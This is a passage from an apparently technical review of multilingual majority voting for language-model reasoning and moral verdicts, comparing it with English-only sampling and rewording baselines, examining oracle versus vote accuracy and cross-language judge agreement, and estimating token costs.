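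The paper's headline result for MGSM, a gain of "4.1%-18.5%", has the same problem. It compares the best set of six languages, using more than 20 answers, with ten answers in each language alone. The gain was 4.1 points over English and 18.5 over Telugu. The plain eleven-language vote gives a better estimate of what a user would gain over English, 2.8 points, because it didn't require choosing languages with hindsight.

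### Changing the language or changing the wording

A vote over several prompts does not require several languages. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, compared translation with two ways of varying an English prompt. In one, they used eight different orders of the few worked examples that began the prompt. In the other, they had the model reword the question, which gave four new answers to add to the original one.

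The multilingual vote used one answer in each of eight languages. It excluded Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, in which many of the models scored very badly.

The experiments covered 12 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Besides MGSM, they used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that was machine-translated for the study. On MGSM, the multilingual vote beat a single English answer for nine models, tied for one and did worse for two, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral-8B. On MATH500, it beat a single English answer for all 12, by 1.6 to 12.0 points.

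In one question, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days, and the model must find his total hours over 16 weeks. In English, Qwen2.5-72B counted some days once instead of adding up all five, and answered 160. In Bengali it made a similar mistake and answered 112. It correctly answered 272 in the other nine languages, so the vote corrected both mistakes. The two wrong answers were different numbers, but both would have counted as votes for "no" if the question had been whether the total exceeds 200 hours.

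The averages below compare the methods across the 12 models and are calculated from Lai and colleagues' scores. Each combined vote has 12 answers because the two methods it combines share the original English answer.

| What varied | Answers | MGSM | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one English answer) | 1 | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Order of the examples, in English | 8 | 89.5% | 55.9% |
| Wording, in English | 5 | 91.5% | 56.9% |
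| Language | 8 | 89.7% | 56.4% |
| Order and wording, in English | 12 | 90.4% | 58.9% |
| Wording and language | 12 | 92.4% | 60.9% |

Voting over eight answers to a question that varied only in language did no better than voting over five answers to a question that varied only in wording. On MGSM, rewording did better for 10 of the 12 models. Rewording the question in English can therefore provide most of the gain that a multilingual vote has over a single English answer.

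The last two rows are better evidence for translation. Both votes use 12 answers, and the vote that includes other languages scores about two points higher on each test set. It did better for nine of the 12 models on MGSM, tying for the other three, and for ten on MATH500. Other languages seem to help in a way that rewording in English does not. But reordering the examples rarely changed a model's answer, so eight of the 12 answers in the English vote were nearly copies of one another. An English vote with 12 different rewordings might have closed the gap.

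Lai and colleagues also compared the multilingual vote with repeated sampling in English, using the same number of answers for each method. The multilingual vote was slightly worse for Llama 3.1, but better for Qwen2.5 when each method used at least 16 answers.

In the same study, models whose answers stayed the same under reordering or rewording tended to be more accurate. Agreement across languages was only weakly correlated with accuracy, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The study covered only 12 models, so this is limited evidence, but it's a reason not to choose a model for moral questions just because its answers agree across languages.

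### Questions of fact

The largest gains come from factual questions, where a model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* gives the example of an Italian question about the degree of Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine lawyer. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when it used English as an intermediate language, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it used Spanish.

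The experiments used six models, including large commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two sets of questions. One has about 18,000 questions on general facts in 13 languages. The other covers subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. The combined scores below come from the counting prompt for the general facts and the prompt with the added warning for the one-language facts.

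| Method | General facts | One-language facts |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer in the user's language | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| 13 answers in the user's language, combined | 61.2% | 50.6% |
| One answer by way of English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| One answer in each language, combined | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| One answer in a language the model chose | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| 13 answers, the model choosing each time | 75.0% | 59.3% |

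On general facts, the multilingual vote beat 13 answers in the user's own language by 11.1 points. Combining those 13 answers differently raised their score to 64.0%, which would cut the lead to 8.3 points. So the gain comes mostly from the change of language, not the number of answers. But a single answer by way of English also beat the 13 answers in the user's language. The table has no row for 13 answers by way of English, the baseline with the same number of answers that would matter most to a Japanese or Arabic speaker.

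The results for questions asked in English nearly provide that comparison, because the user's language is English. On general facts, the multilingual vote scored 74.1% and 13 English answers scored 70.0%, a lead of 4.1 points. For Japanese questions, the lead was 18.8 points. On one-language facts, the multilingual vote scored slightly lower for English questions, at 50.8% against 53.9%, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

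When the prompt had the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language, a single answer was almost as accurate as the vote over every language. On one-language facts, this method was slightly more accurate than directing the model to use the language that had the Wikipedia article, which scored 51.0%.

For the legal-aid office, the nearest equivalent to a fact's origin is the language of the law that governs the lease. If the model knows German tenancy law best in German, prompting it in German may work better than taking a majority vote across five languages. The question about the daughter's lie isn't tied to a particular language in this way.

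Combining the answers also discarded many correct ones. On general facts, at least one of the 13 languages had the right answer for 86.3% of questions (the oracle accuracy), while the combined answer was right for 72.3%. Oracle accuracy is a useful upper limit when a question has many possible answers, but is of little use when there are only two labels, because whenever two languages disagree, one of them is right.

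### Choosing only among answers the user's language already gave

In an ordinary multilingual vote, the winning answer may be one that the model never gave in the user's language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) tested a rule that prevents this. The model answers eight times in each of English, Japanese and Chinese. For a Japanese user, the rule allows only answers that the model gave in Japanese, and uses the English and Chinese counts to help choose between them.

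Suppose a model's Japanese answers to an arithmetic problem are 12 four times, 18 three times and 20 once, and most of its English and Chinese answers are 18. A vote over the Japanese answers alone would return 12, but the rule returns 18. If all the English and Chinese answers were 25, the rule still could not return 25, because that answer never appeared in Japanese.

Zhou and colleagues asked whether models do worse in Japanese because they never produce the right answer or because they produce it but don't select it. They compared the rule with a majority vote over the eight answers in the user's language.

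| Model and test set | Majority in the user's language | With help from other languages | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MGSM | 86.7% | 89.5% | 24 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 77.6% | 86.7% | 71 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 123 | 14 |

The accuracies are averages over the three languages. For the last row, two reviewers checked the Japanese translations and removed 17 of the 500 problems because the translation had lost a diagram or changed the answer.

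Most of the improvement was in Japanese, where accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.8% to 66.3%. It rose by about two points in each of the other languages. On MGSM, Qwen3-8B had 38 cases in which the right answer was among the eight but the majority was wrong, and the rule fixed 24 of them. A stricter version, which changed the answer only if both other languages supported the new one, kept 22 of those 24 corrections and turned two right answers wrong instead of three.

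These corrections are too numerous and too one-sided to be luck, but the comparison is not a same-budget one. The rule draws on 24 answers and the baseline on eight. English alone also did better on the harder set. Eight English answers scored 75.4% on MATH-500, so giving every user the English majority would have beaten the rule's average of 73.7% with a third of the answers. (A real Japanese user would lose some of that advantage when the system translated her question into English.)

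The rule would work differently on a moral question with two possible verdicts. If the model answers "wrong" five times and "acceptable" three times in Hindi, it has given both verdicts, so the rule excludes neither and the answers in other languages can decide the outcome. If it answers "wrong" all eight times in Hindi, the other languages can't change the verdict. Someone who thinks a consistent difference between languages may reflect a real difference in norms could see that as an advantage. But verdicts would be less stable across languages, since a Hindi speaker could still get "wrong" while an English speaker gets "acceptable".

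### Where the gains came from

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and none was newer than November 2025. Yu and colleagues chose small models because they expected them to benefit most. The training experiments in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* also used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models can still gain, as Qwen2.5-72B did on MATH500, but they have little room to improve on easy questions. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B already got 93.2% of MGSM right in English, and the vote added a net six correct answers. *AdaMCoT* reports only marginal benefits from translation-based methods on models already strong in many languages.

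Many of the largest gains reflect differences in a model's accuracy between languages. The vote helped users of a weak language a lot, but translating their questions into English would often have given them most of the benefit. Gains over the best language were usually a few points, and they were larger when other languages were nearly as good. In Lai and colleagues' results, Aya-expanse-32B scored 86.0% on MGSM in English, 84.4% in Spanish and 81.2% in Russian, and the vote raised its English score by 4.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8%, 73.6% and 68.0% in the same languages, and the vote lowered its English score by 2.0 points.

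All of these questions also had one right answer, and most had many possible wrong ones, which favours a vote. Even so, the advantage is not guaranteed. On harder science questions, Gao and colleagues found that using several languages raised oracle accuracy, but much of that gain was lost under majority voting. XCOPA was the only test here with two options, as a typical moral verdict has, and it had no same-budget baseline.

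## Experiments in which a multilingual vote did not raise accuracy

Gao and colleagues found that a multilingual vote was usually less accurate than English alone. They gave science and mathematics questions in 17 languages to three large models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model. The languages included English, Spanish, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

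The science questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each. For the multilingual vote, each model answered once in each of four languages. The two baselines also used four answers per question. In one, the model answered the English question four times with different random seeds, and in the other it answered four rewordings of that question. The scores below, in per cent, use professional translations and are averages over random sets of four answers.

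| Model | Oracle: repeated English | Oracle: reworded English | Oracle: four languages | Vote: repeated English | Vote: reworded English | Vote: four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

For all three models, asking in four languages was the most likely to produce at least one right answer, but a majority vote over those answers was 1.0 to 2.9 points less accurate than a vote over repeated English answers. Choosing the languages in hindsight helped a little. The sets with the highest oracle accuracy (the share of questions with at least one right answer) beat both English baselines in two of six comparisons, which covered three models, each with professional and machine translations.

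The vote still did much better than a typical single answer. Qwen2.5-72B was right 41.5% of the time in an average language, so voting over four languages added about ten points. Voting over English answers did better because English was a stronger language to start from. (Gao and colleagues don't say how they settled ties, which are common with four answers, and a lenient rule would raise every vote score in the table.)

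The highest vote score on the science questions, 66.3%, came from prompting R1-Distill to reason in one of several listed languages other than English. The model still used English 99.9% of the time, so the gain can't have come from using other languages.

Repeated English answers to the MGSM mathematics problems were already right about 92% to 94% of the time, which left little room for a multilingual vote to improve accuracy. Voting across four random languages scored 91.7%, 92.0% and 92.6% for the three models, compared with 92.5%, 92.0% and 94.0% for repeated English and 91.0%, 90.8% and 91.4% for rewordings. Replacing two of the four rewordings with versions in two other languages raised the rewording scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that rewording and translation work better together, although the gains are small.

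Professional translation made almost no difference to the votes on science questions, probably because these questions are full of technical terms, numbers and formulas that machine translation handles well, and are hard because of the science. On MGSM, voting hid a large drop in Bengali accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.2% in Bengali with professional translations but 29.2% with machine translations, yet the average accuracy of votes over four languages fell by only one point. Poor translation can't be the whole cause of the Bengali drop, because Llama 3.1 scored 81.6% on the same machine-translated text.

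### Why oracle accuracy is so much higher than vote accuracy

Qwen2.5-72B's oracle accuracy on GPQA rose as Gao and colleagues added languages, but its vote accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the right answer often comes from a few languages while most of the others are wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right in 5 of 17 languages and gives the same wrong answer in the other 12. The table shows the results for random sets of these languages.

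| Languages asked | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |
| 17 | 100% | 0% |

When a model answers a question correctly in most languages, adding languages makes the vote more likely to be right. But Qwen2.5-72B was right less than half the time in an average language, so many of the questions were probably like the one in the table. Part of the decline comes from how Gao and colleagues drew the curve. They plotted the best result for each number of languages, choosing from many sets of four but only one set of 17.

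They also concluded that vote accuracy depends on choosing good languages, while oracle accuracy doesn't. But both can fall by similar amounts. For Llama 3.1 with machine translations, moving from a favourable set of languages to a random one lowered oracle accuracy by 5.9 points and vote accuracy by 5.4 points. The multilingual oracle score was far enough above English to stay ahead after a poor choice of languages, but the vote score was not. A weak language also harms oracle accuracy less, because the oracle needs only one right answer, while a weak language can add a wrong answer to the vote.

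Oracle accuracy on multiple-choice questions can be high even when the answers are random guesses. Four random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 68.4% of the time, which is close to Qwen2.5-72B's 70.0%, and 17 guesses would include it 99.2% of the time. On a question with two labels, four guesses would include the right one 93.8% of the time. A method can therefore raise oracle accuracy just by making the answers more varied. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) similarly argues that, with many tries, this kind of score mostly measures whether a model has any chance of answering a question correctly, rather than how reliably it does so.

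Oracle accuracy is easy to mistake for accuracy that a user could achieve. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) summarises Gao and colleagues as showing that combining reasoning across languages can beat English-only reasoning by up to ten points. That gain was in oracle accuracy, and a user could get it only by knowing which of the answers was right.

Oracle accuracy can also be well above vote accuracy when all the answers are in one language. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), models answered each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 32 times. Oracle accuracy was 22.4 points above vote accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 points above for Qwen3-4B.

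Some of the gain that seems possible from using several answerers can be luck. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem with hindsight covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. When they shuffled the recorded results among the copies, so that no copy could have real strengths, the apparent advantage was still 9.6 points. Neither voting among the copies nor using programs to choose a copy for each problem brought a detectable gain.

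The repeated-English baseline also benefits from luck, which partly protects Gao and colleagues' comparison from this problem. A researcher with several answers per language could shuffle them among languages in the same way to test whether particular languages suit particular questions.

If some languages do have the right answer when the majority is wrong, a better way of choosing might find it. When Llama 3.1 chose by comparing its own answers in pairs, over a favourable set of four languages, it was right 39.3% of the time, against 50.2% for a vote over the same answers. *Best-of-L* (2025) had more success with a separate model trained to score mathematical answers. Choosing among answers in several languages beat choosing among English answers when there were few to choose from, but the advantage disappeared with more answers. Training such a scorer takes many questions with known answers,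 and the question about the daughter's lie has no agreed answer.

### Judging whether an answer is right

The closest published test to a vote on moral verdicts is Fu and Lu's. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, questions that each had one proposed answer, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the proposed answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The multilingual vote used four randomly selected languages. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for methods in which the model reconsiders its verdict.

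| Test set | One verdict | Vote in one language | Vote over languages | Reconsidering in one language | Reconsidering with other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.64 | 59.00 | 49.00 | 60.69 | 63.36 |
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 66.96 | 67.86 | 50.44 | 68.75 | 72.92 |
| Wino-X-Mt (translation) | 48.97 | 48.08 | 50.15 | 48.97 | 50.44 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.49 | 74.42 | 75.28 | 75.56 | 78.84 |
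| Belebele (reading) | 62.53 | 62.54 | 63.70 | 63.46 | 63.92 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.18 | 56.11 | 57.14 | 58.49 | 60.27 |

Voting across languages raised accuracy by about one percentage point on story endings, reading and knowledge, compared with either a single verdict or a vote within one language. On Belebele, which has 135 test questions per language, that is fewer than two questions. On XCOPA and Wino-X, the vote's accuracy fell to chance. Every method was at chance on the translation task, so that result is not evidence for or against voting.

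Fu and Lu attribute the falls in accuracy to verdicts that are too noisy to combine by simple voting, and their appendix explains no more. But noise alone doesn't easily account for the falls, because if single verdicts are right 59% or 67% of the time, a majority vote over them should normally keep some of that accuracy.

Ties may have caused the low score on Wino-X, since four languages can split two to two and the paper gives no rule for ties. Counting every tie as a mistake could lower the score a lot. But it should also have lowered the scores on XStoryCloze and Belebele, where kappa was about as low and the vote did slightly better than a single verdict.

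The Wino-X score of 50.44% is also odd. The test set has 84 questions in each of four languages, and no number of correct answers out of 84, or out of all 336 versions, gives 50.44%, even averaged over five runs. The other four scores in that row are all possible. The translation set has 113 questions, and 57 correct answers out of 113 would give 50.44%, so Fu and Lu may have entered a figure from the wrong test. They may instead have left some questions out of the vote. Until someone repeats the experiment, the two scores at chance are weak evidence that voting does serious harm.

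### Showing the model its disagreement

In Fu and Lu's own method, SEMJ, the model translates the question into four languages, then gives a verdict and a short reason in each. If the verdicts conflict, the model receives all of them with their reasons and judges again in each language, for up to three rounds. The process stops early once more than 80% of the pairs of verdicts agree. With four languages, this requires a unanimous verdict, because in a three-to-one split only 50% of the pairs agree.

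In one XCOPA example, a secretary puts a caller on hold, and the proposed effect is that the caller waits on the line. In Chinese, the model first answered that this effect was incorrect, reasoning that the secretary had transferred the call so that the caller wouldn't have to wait. In Turkish, it answered that the effect was correct, because being put on hold means waiting. After seeing both answers and the reasons for them, the model changed its Chinese answer to "correct".

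SEMJ was the most accurate method on all six sets, improving on a single verdict by 1.4 to 6.0 points. On XCOPA, reconsidering in one language accounted for 2.1 points of the gain, and bringing in other languages added another 2.7. SEMJ also raised the XCOPA accuracy of larger models, from 82.82% to 85.36% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.45% to 88.55% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fu and Lu don't report a multilingual vote for either model.

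These gains require more calls to the model. A question that goes through three rounds needs at least 12 verdicts, compared with four for a four-language vote, and both methods also need translations. SEMJ also lacks the vote's main attraction for moral questions, that every user gets the same verdict. It returns a separate verdict in each language, and on XCOPA kappa rose only from 0.40 to 0.45. The method works best when one of the conflicting reasons is plainly better, as in the example of the caller. In the daughter's case, the reasons for "acceptable" and "wrong" may both be good.

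### What a change of language does to a verdict

In the earlier study by Fu and Liu, five models judged answers on five tasks covering 25 languages. The 25 values of kappa for their yes-or-no verdicts average 0.24 and range from 0.07 to 0.54. (The paper's abstract gives the average as about 0.3.) Agreement was lowest for low-resource languages. When Llama 3.3 judged mathematics answers, its Telugu verdicts agreed with its English ones no more often than expected by chance. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably raised agreement.

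To make verdicts more consistent, Fu and Liu proposed a majority vote over three models rather than over languages. Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B each judged the answer in the user's language, and the majority decided. Verdicts can still differ between languages, because the models vote separately in each one. Fu and Liu compared the vote with the least consistent of the three models and found that kappa was usually higher for the vote. Compared with the most consistent model, the vote had a higher kappa on only two of the five yes-or-no tasks, and on none of the five when the models gave grades from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu didn't report the vote's accuracy.

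Low agreement between languages would help a vote if other languages often corrected mistakes made in English. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) counts how often that happens. Three models judged one correct and one incorrect option for each of 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 and Jev, which outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text.

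| Judge | Verdicts matching English | Kappa over 23 languages | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | 97.3% | 93.1% |

When the language changed from English to a low-resource one, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts went from right to wrong, and only 1.4% went from wrong to right. In most of the new mistakes, Jev accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Qwen3.8-27B tended instead to reject correct answers.

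If Jev leans towards "correct" in Yoruba, Odia and Burmese alike, those three votes will often be wrong together. GPT-6.1's verdicts in other languages matched its English ones so often that a vote could change very few of them. Liu and colleagues didn't test a vote, but they had the verdicts on each question needed to score one.

Switching from English to another high-resource language can also lower accuracy. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested four models on judging which of two answers was better. Switching from English to Chinese changed 14.4% of GPT-4.1 Mini's judgments and lowered its accuracy from 78.8% to 72.8%. For DeepSeek, the most accurate of the four, the switch changed 11.1% of judgments and lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 87.8%.

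### Why some experiments favour the vote and others don't

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. *x1* (2026) reports that a vote over ten languages did substantially better on mathematics than the models' original performance, but this compares ten answers with one. Gao and colleagues' experiment also succeeded by that standard, since the votes scored higher than the models' single answers to the science questions, which were right about 45% of the time.

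Compared with a vote over a similar number of English answers, the multilingual vote was slightly more accurate in Yu and colleagues' experiment and slightly less accurate in Lai and colleagues' and Gao and colleagues'. These results are only a few points apart, and luck and the choice of model could produce differences of that size.

The choice of languages explains some of the remaining difference between the two groups' results. Lai and colleagues left out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while Gao and colleagues' random sets included all three. On MGSM, Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.8% with a vote over Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Chinese, and 94.0% with a vote over Arabic, Czech, English and Korean. The second score is slightly above the 93.6% from a favourable set of four English answers. But someone who wants to include speakers of low-resource languages can't leave those languages out.

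Model size explains less, since Yu and colleagues saw gains with small models, Fu and Lu's worst results also came from a small model, and Lai and colleagues saw gains on hard mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter model. The particular model seems to matter more than its size. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four judge models across 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the judged text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. Because the effects vary this much between models, a vote that works for one judge needs to be tested again on another.

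The type of question matters most for moral verdicts. When a question has many possible answers, mistakes can scatter and cancel out. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) supports this view. It tested a method that gives a model several translations of a question and asks for one answer. With this method, the share of questions that Gemini and GPT models got right in both the original language and another one rose by 8% to 13% in relative terms. The paper takes this as evidence that mistakes across languages are unbiased, meaning that they don't lean towards any particular wrong answer. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and Jev's mistakes in low-resource languages leaned one way.

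The two experiments on XCOPA suggest that even the form of a two-way question could matter. Voting raised accuracy in Qin and colleagues' experiment but lowered it in Fu and Lu's. The experiments used different models and also posed the task differently. Qin and colleagues gave their model two possible causes or effects and had it choose the likelier one, so a tendency to answer "correct" couldn't affect the result. Fu and Lu gave theirs only one and had it judge whether it was correct. Asking whether the daughter's lie was acceptable is more like Fu and Lu's task, so if a model is more likely to answer "wrong" in some languages, that tendency will affect the vote.

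## Cost compared with one language, and ways to use fewer languages

A five-language vote needs five answers and usually four translations, so it costs more than five times as much as one English answer. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

If the system asks in k languages, the number of tokens it uses is

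C = Σᵢ [Tᵢ + nᵢ(Qᵢ + Aᵢ)] + G

For language i, Tᵢ is the number of tokens needed to translate the question, Qᵢ is the length of the translated question, nᵢ is the number of answers, and Aᵢ is the average length of an answer. G covers any final call to the model, for example to translate the winning reasoning for the user, and can be zero.

### Why some languages take more tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build that list mostly from English text, so a common English word is often one token while a Hindi or Amharic word may take several. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table shows some of the results as multiples of the English count.

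| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Chinese | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 2.97 | 5.15 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.69 | 3.83 |

Writing the same text in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili takes 6.31 times as many tokens as English alone with OpenAI's tokenizer, and 10.48 times as many with Qwen2.5's. These ratios can change quickly. OpenAI's previous tokenizer needed 5.41 times as many tokens for Hindi alone as for English.

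Part of the difference is that translations can be longer than the original. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that French translations of English news had 18% more characters, and that tokenizers also used 11% to 33% more tokens per character. Script doesn't fully explain the difference either. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Equal amounts of training text wouldn't remove the gap. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on one language. Their token counts still differed widely between languages after controlling for the amount of text and the size of the token list.

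### A worked example

Suppose an English speaker asks about the daughter's lie. The prompt is 200 tokens long and each English answer is 500. Prompts and answers in the other languages are longer by the OpenAI ratios above, and the model makes each translation in a separate call. Input tokens cost $2 per million, the price Serval gives for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price of output tokens, $12 per million, is an assumption.

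| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One English answer | 200 | 500 | $6.40 |
| Five English answers | 1,000 | 2,500 | $32.00 |
| Five-language vote | 2,062 | 4,217 | $54.73 |

The five-language vote costs 8.6 times as much as one English answer and 1.7 times as much as a vote over five English answers. Translation accounts for $14.34 of the $22.73 difference between the two votes, and longer prompts and answers account for the rest. A baseline that matches budgets by number of answers therefore favors the multilingual vote, because the same money would buy eight English answers.

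The cost gap narrows if the model reasons at length. With English answers of 5,000 tokens, translation adds little to the total, and the multilingual vote costs only 1.3 times as much as five English answers.

The weakest assumption is that answers lengthen in the same proportion as translated text. A model might reason more briefly in Swahili because it stops early, or answer a Hindi question with English reasoning. In *Less Languages, Less Tokens*, when models were sampled repeatedly in a single language, their reasoning was sometimes much longer in English and Chinese than in other languages. Zhu and Wang (2026) plan 47,520 model runs in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* to separate the effects of the question's language and the reasoning's language, but they have no results yet.

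For a legal-aid office with 10,000 short claims, the vote would cost about $547 and single English answers about $64. Both are probably small compared with the cost of staff time. Long files cost more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's price per input token doubles for prompts above 200,000 tokens. If its tokenizer needs 1.34 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, as Serval measured for Google's Gemma 3, a tenant's file of 150,000 tokens in English would be 201,000 in Hindi. The input would then cost about 80 cents in Hindi, compared with 30 cents in English.

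### Waiting time

If the system runs the five languages in parallel, the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes, including its translation. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an English answer takes 5 seconds. Hindi, the slowest language in the example, takes about 11 seconds, with 3.1 for translation and 7.7 for the answer. Making every call in turn would take 42 seconds.

So the vote costs almost nine times as much as one English answer but takes only about twice as long. For the same reason, a method that saves many tokens may save much less time.

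### Letting the model choose and weight the languages

In *AutoCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses which languages to use and how much weight to give each. The first prompt contains the question and a description of the available languages, including each one's family and share of the training data. The model picks a set number of them, then assigns each a weight in response to a second prompt. It then reasons in each chosen language, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The model estimates these weights itself, whereas the log-odds weights are based on its measured accuracy in each language.

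In one example, an equally weighted vote over six languages returned the wrong answer, 14, because only English and Russian gave the right one, 30. AutoCAP replaced French and Chinese with Spanish, which gave 30, and Vietnamese, which gave a wrong answer. Three languages were then right and three wrong, and the weighted vote returned 30.

With GPT-3.5 and six languages per question, AutoCAP scored 78.6% on the MGSM mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for Qin and colleagues' equal vote. The choice of languages mattered more than the weights. Accuracy fell to 76.4% when the chosen languages had equal weights, and to 72.0% when the languages were picked at random but the model still weighted them. With three to five languages, AutoCAP beat the equal vote by an average of only 0.4 points.

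Zhang and colleagues reported no token counts. AutoCAP adds two calls per question, so it saves money only if choosing languages well means that fewer are needed, and the 0.4-point gain is weak evidence of that. Other researchers tested AutoCAP on different models in *AdaMCoT*, and it lowered accuracy on the English version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.2% to 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.6% to 53.5% for Qwen2.5 7B.

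### Dropping languages and lines of reasoning early

*Less Languages, Less Tokens* (April 2026) describes a method that chooses languages using the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. The method has four steps.

1. It averages the hidden states for the same set of questions in each language and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. It treats those directions as effects of the language rather than the content, and reduces them in each new hidden state h. If the columns of B are those directions, the adjusted state is h − λBBᵀh, with λ set to 0.4.
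2. It compares the adjusted hidden state for the user's question with the one for each translation, and keeps the 9 to 12 languages with the most similar states.
3. The model starts reasoning in all the chosen languages at once. After a short warm-up, the method tracks how the hidden states change from one layer of the model to the next. It stops 20% to 60% of the lines of reasoning, mainly those whose pattern of change is furthest from the others'.
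4. The remaining lines finish, and their answers go to a vote.

The researchers tested it with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on PolyMath, a mathematics test in 18 languages. This table shows results on the easiest level, with different steps removed.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 83.8% | 3,092 | 24.6 |
| Without adjusting the hidden states | 79.8% | 3,098 | 25.4 |
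| Without stopping lines early | 81.4% | 3,893 | 30.7 |
| Without choosing languages | 84.4% | 5,560 | 36.2 |
| Without any of the three | 85.2% | 7,518 | 35.9 |

The complete method used 59% fewer tokens than the version without any of the three steps and was 1.4 points less accurate. It took only 31% less time, because lines of reasoning that run in parallel add more to the token count than to the running time.

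On a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages, the method scored 43.6% and used 10,544 tokens, while Qin and colleagues' vote scored 40.5% and used 27,679. On PolyMath, the method scored higher than that vote at three of the four difficulty levels and lower at the other, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. The reduction in tokens is therefore much clearer than any gain in accuracy.

To choose the languages, the method needs the question in every candidate language, so it reduces the number of answers the model generates but not the number of translations. It also needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give customers.

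The method keeps the languages in which the model's hidden states for the question are most similar to those for the user's version, and drops lines of reasoning that develop differently from the rest. If hidden states reflect moral judgments as well as understanding, then on moral questions this could remove the languages whose answers are most likely to differ from the answer in the user's language. The chosen set also depends on the user's language, as it does in AutoCAP, so the verdict could again change with the language in which the user asks.

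### Stopping once the result is certain

A simpler way to save money is to ask in one language at a time and stop when the remaining languages can't change the result. With five languages and two labels, that happens once one label has three votes. If the order is random, the expected number of answers depends on how the full vote would have split.

| Full vote | Expected answers before stopping |
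|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 to 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 to 2 | 4.5 |

This rule always returns the same verdict as the full vote, so it needs no experiment to support it. But it saves the fewest queries on divided questions such as the daughter's, and asking in one language at a time makes the user wait longer.

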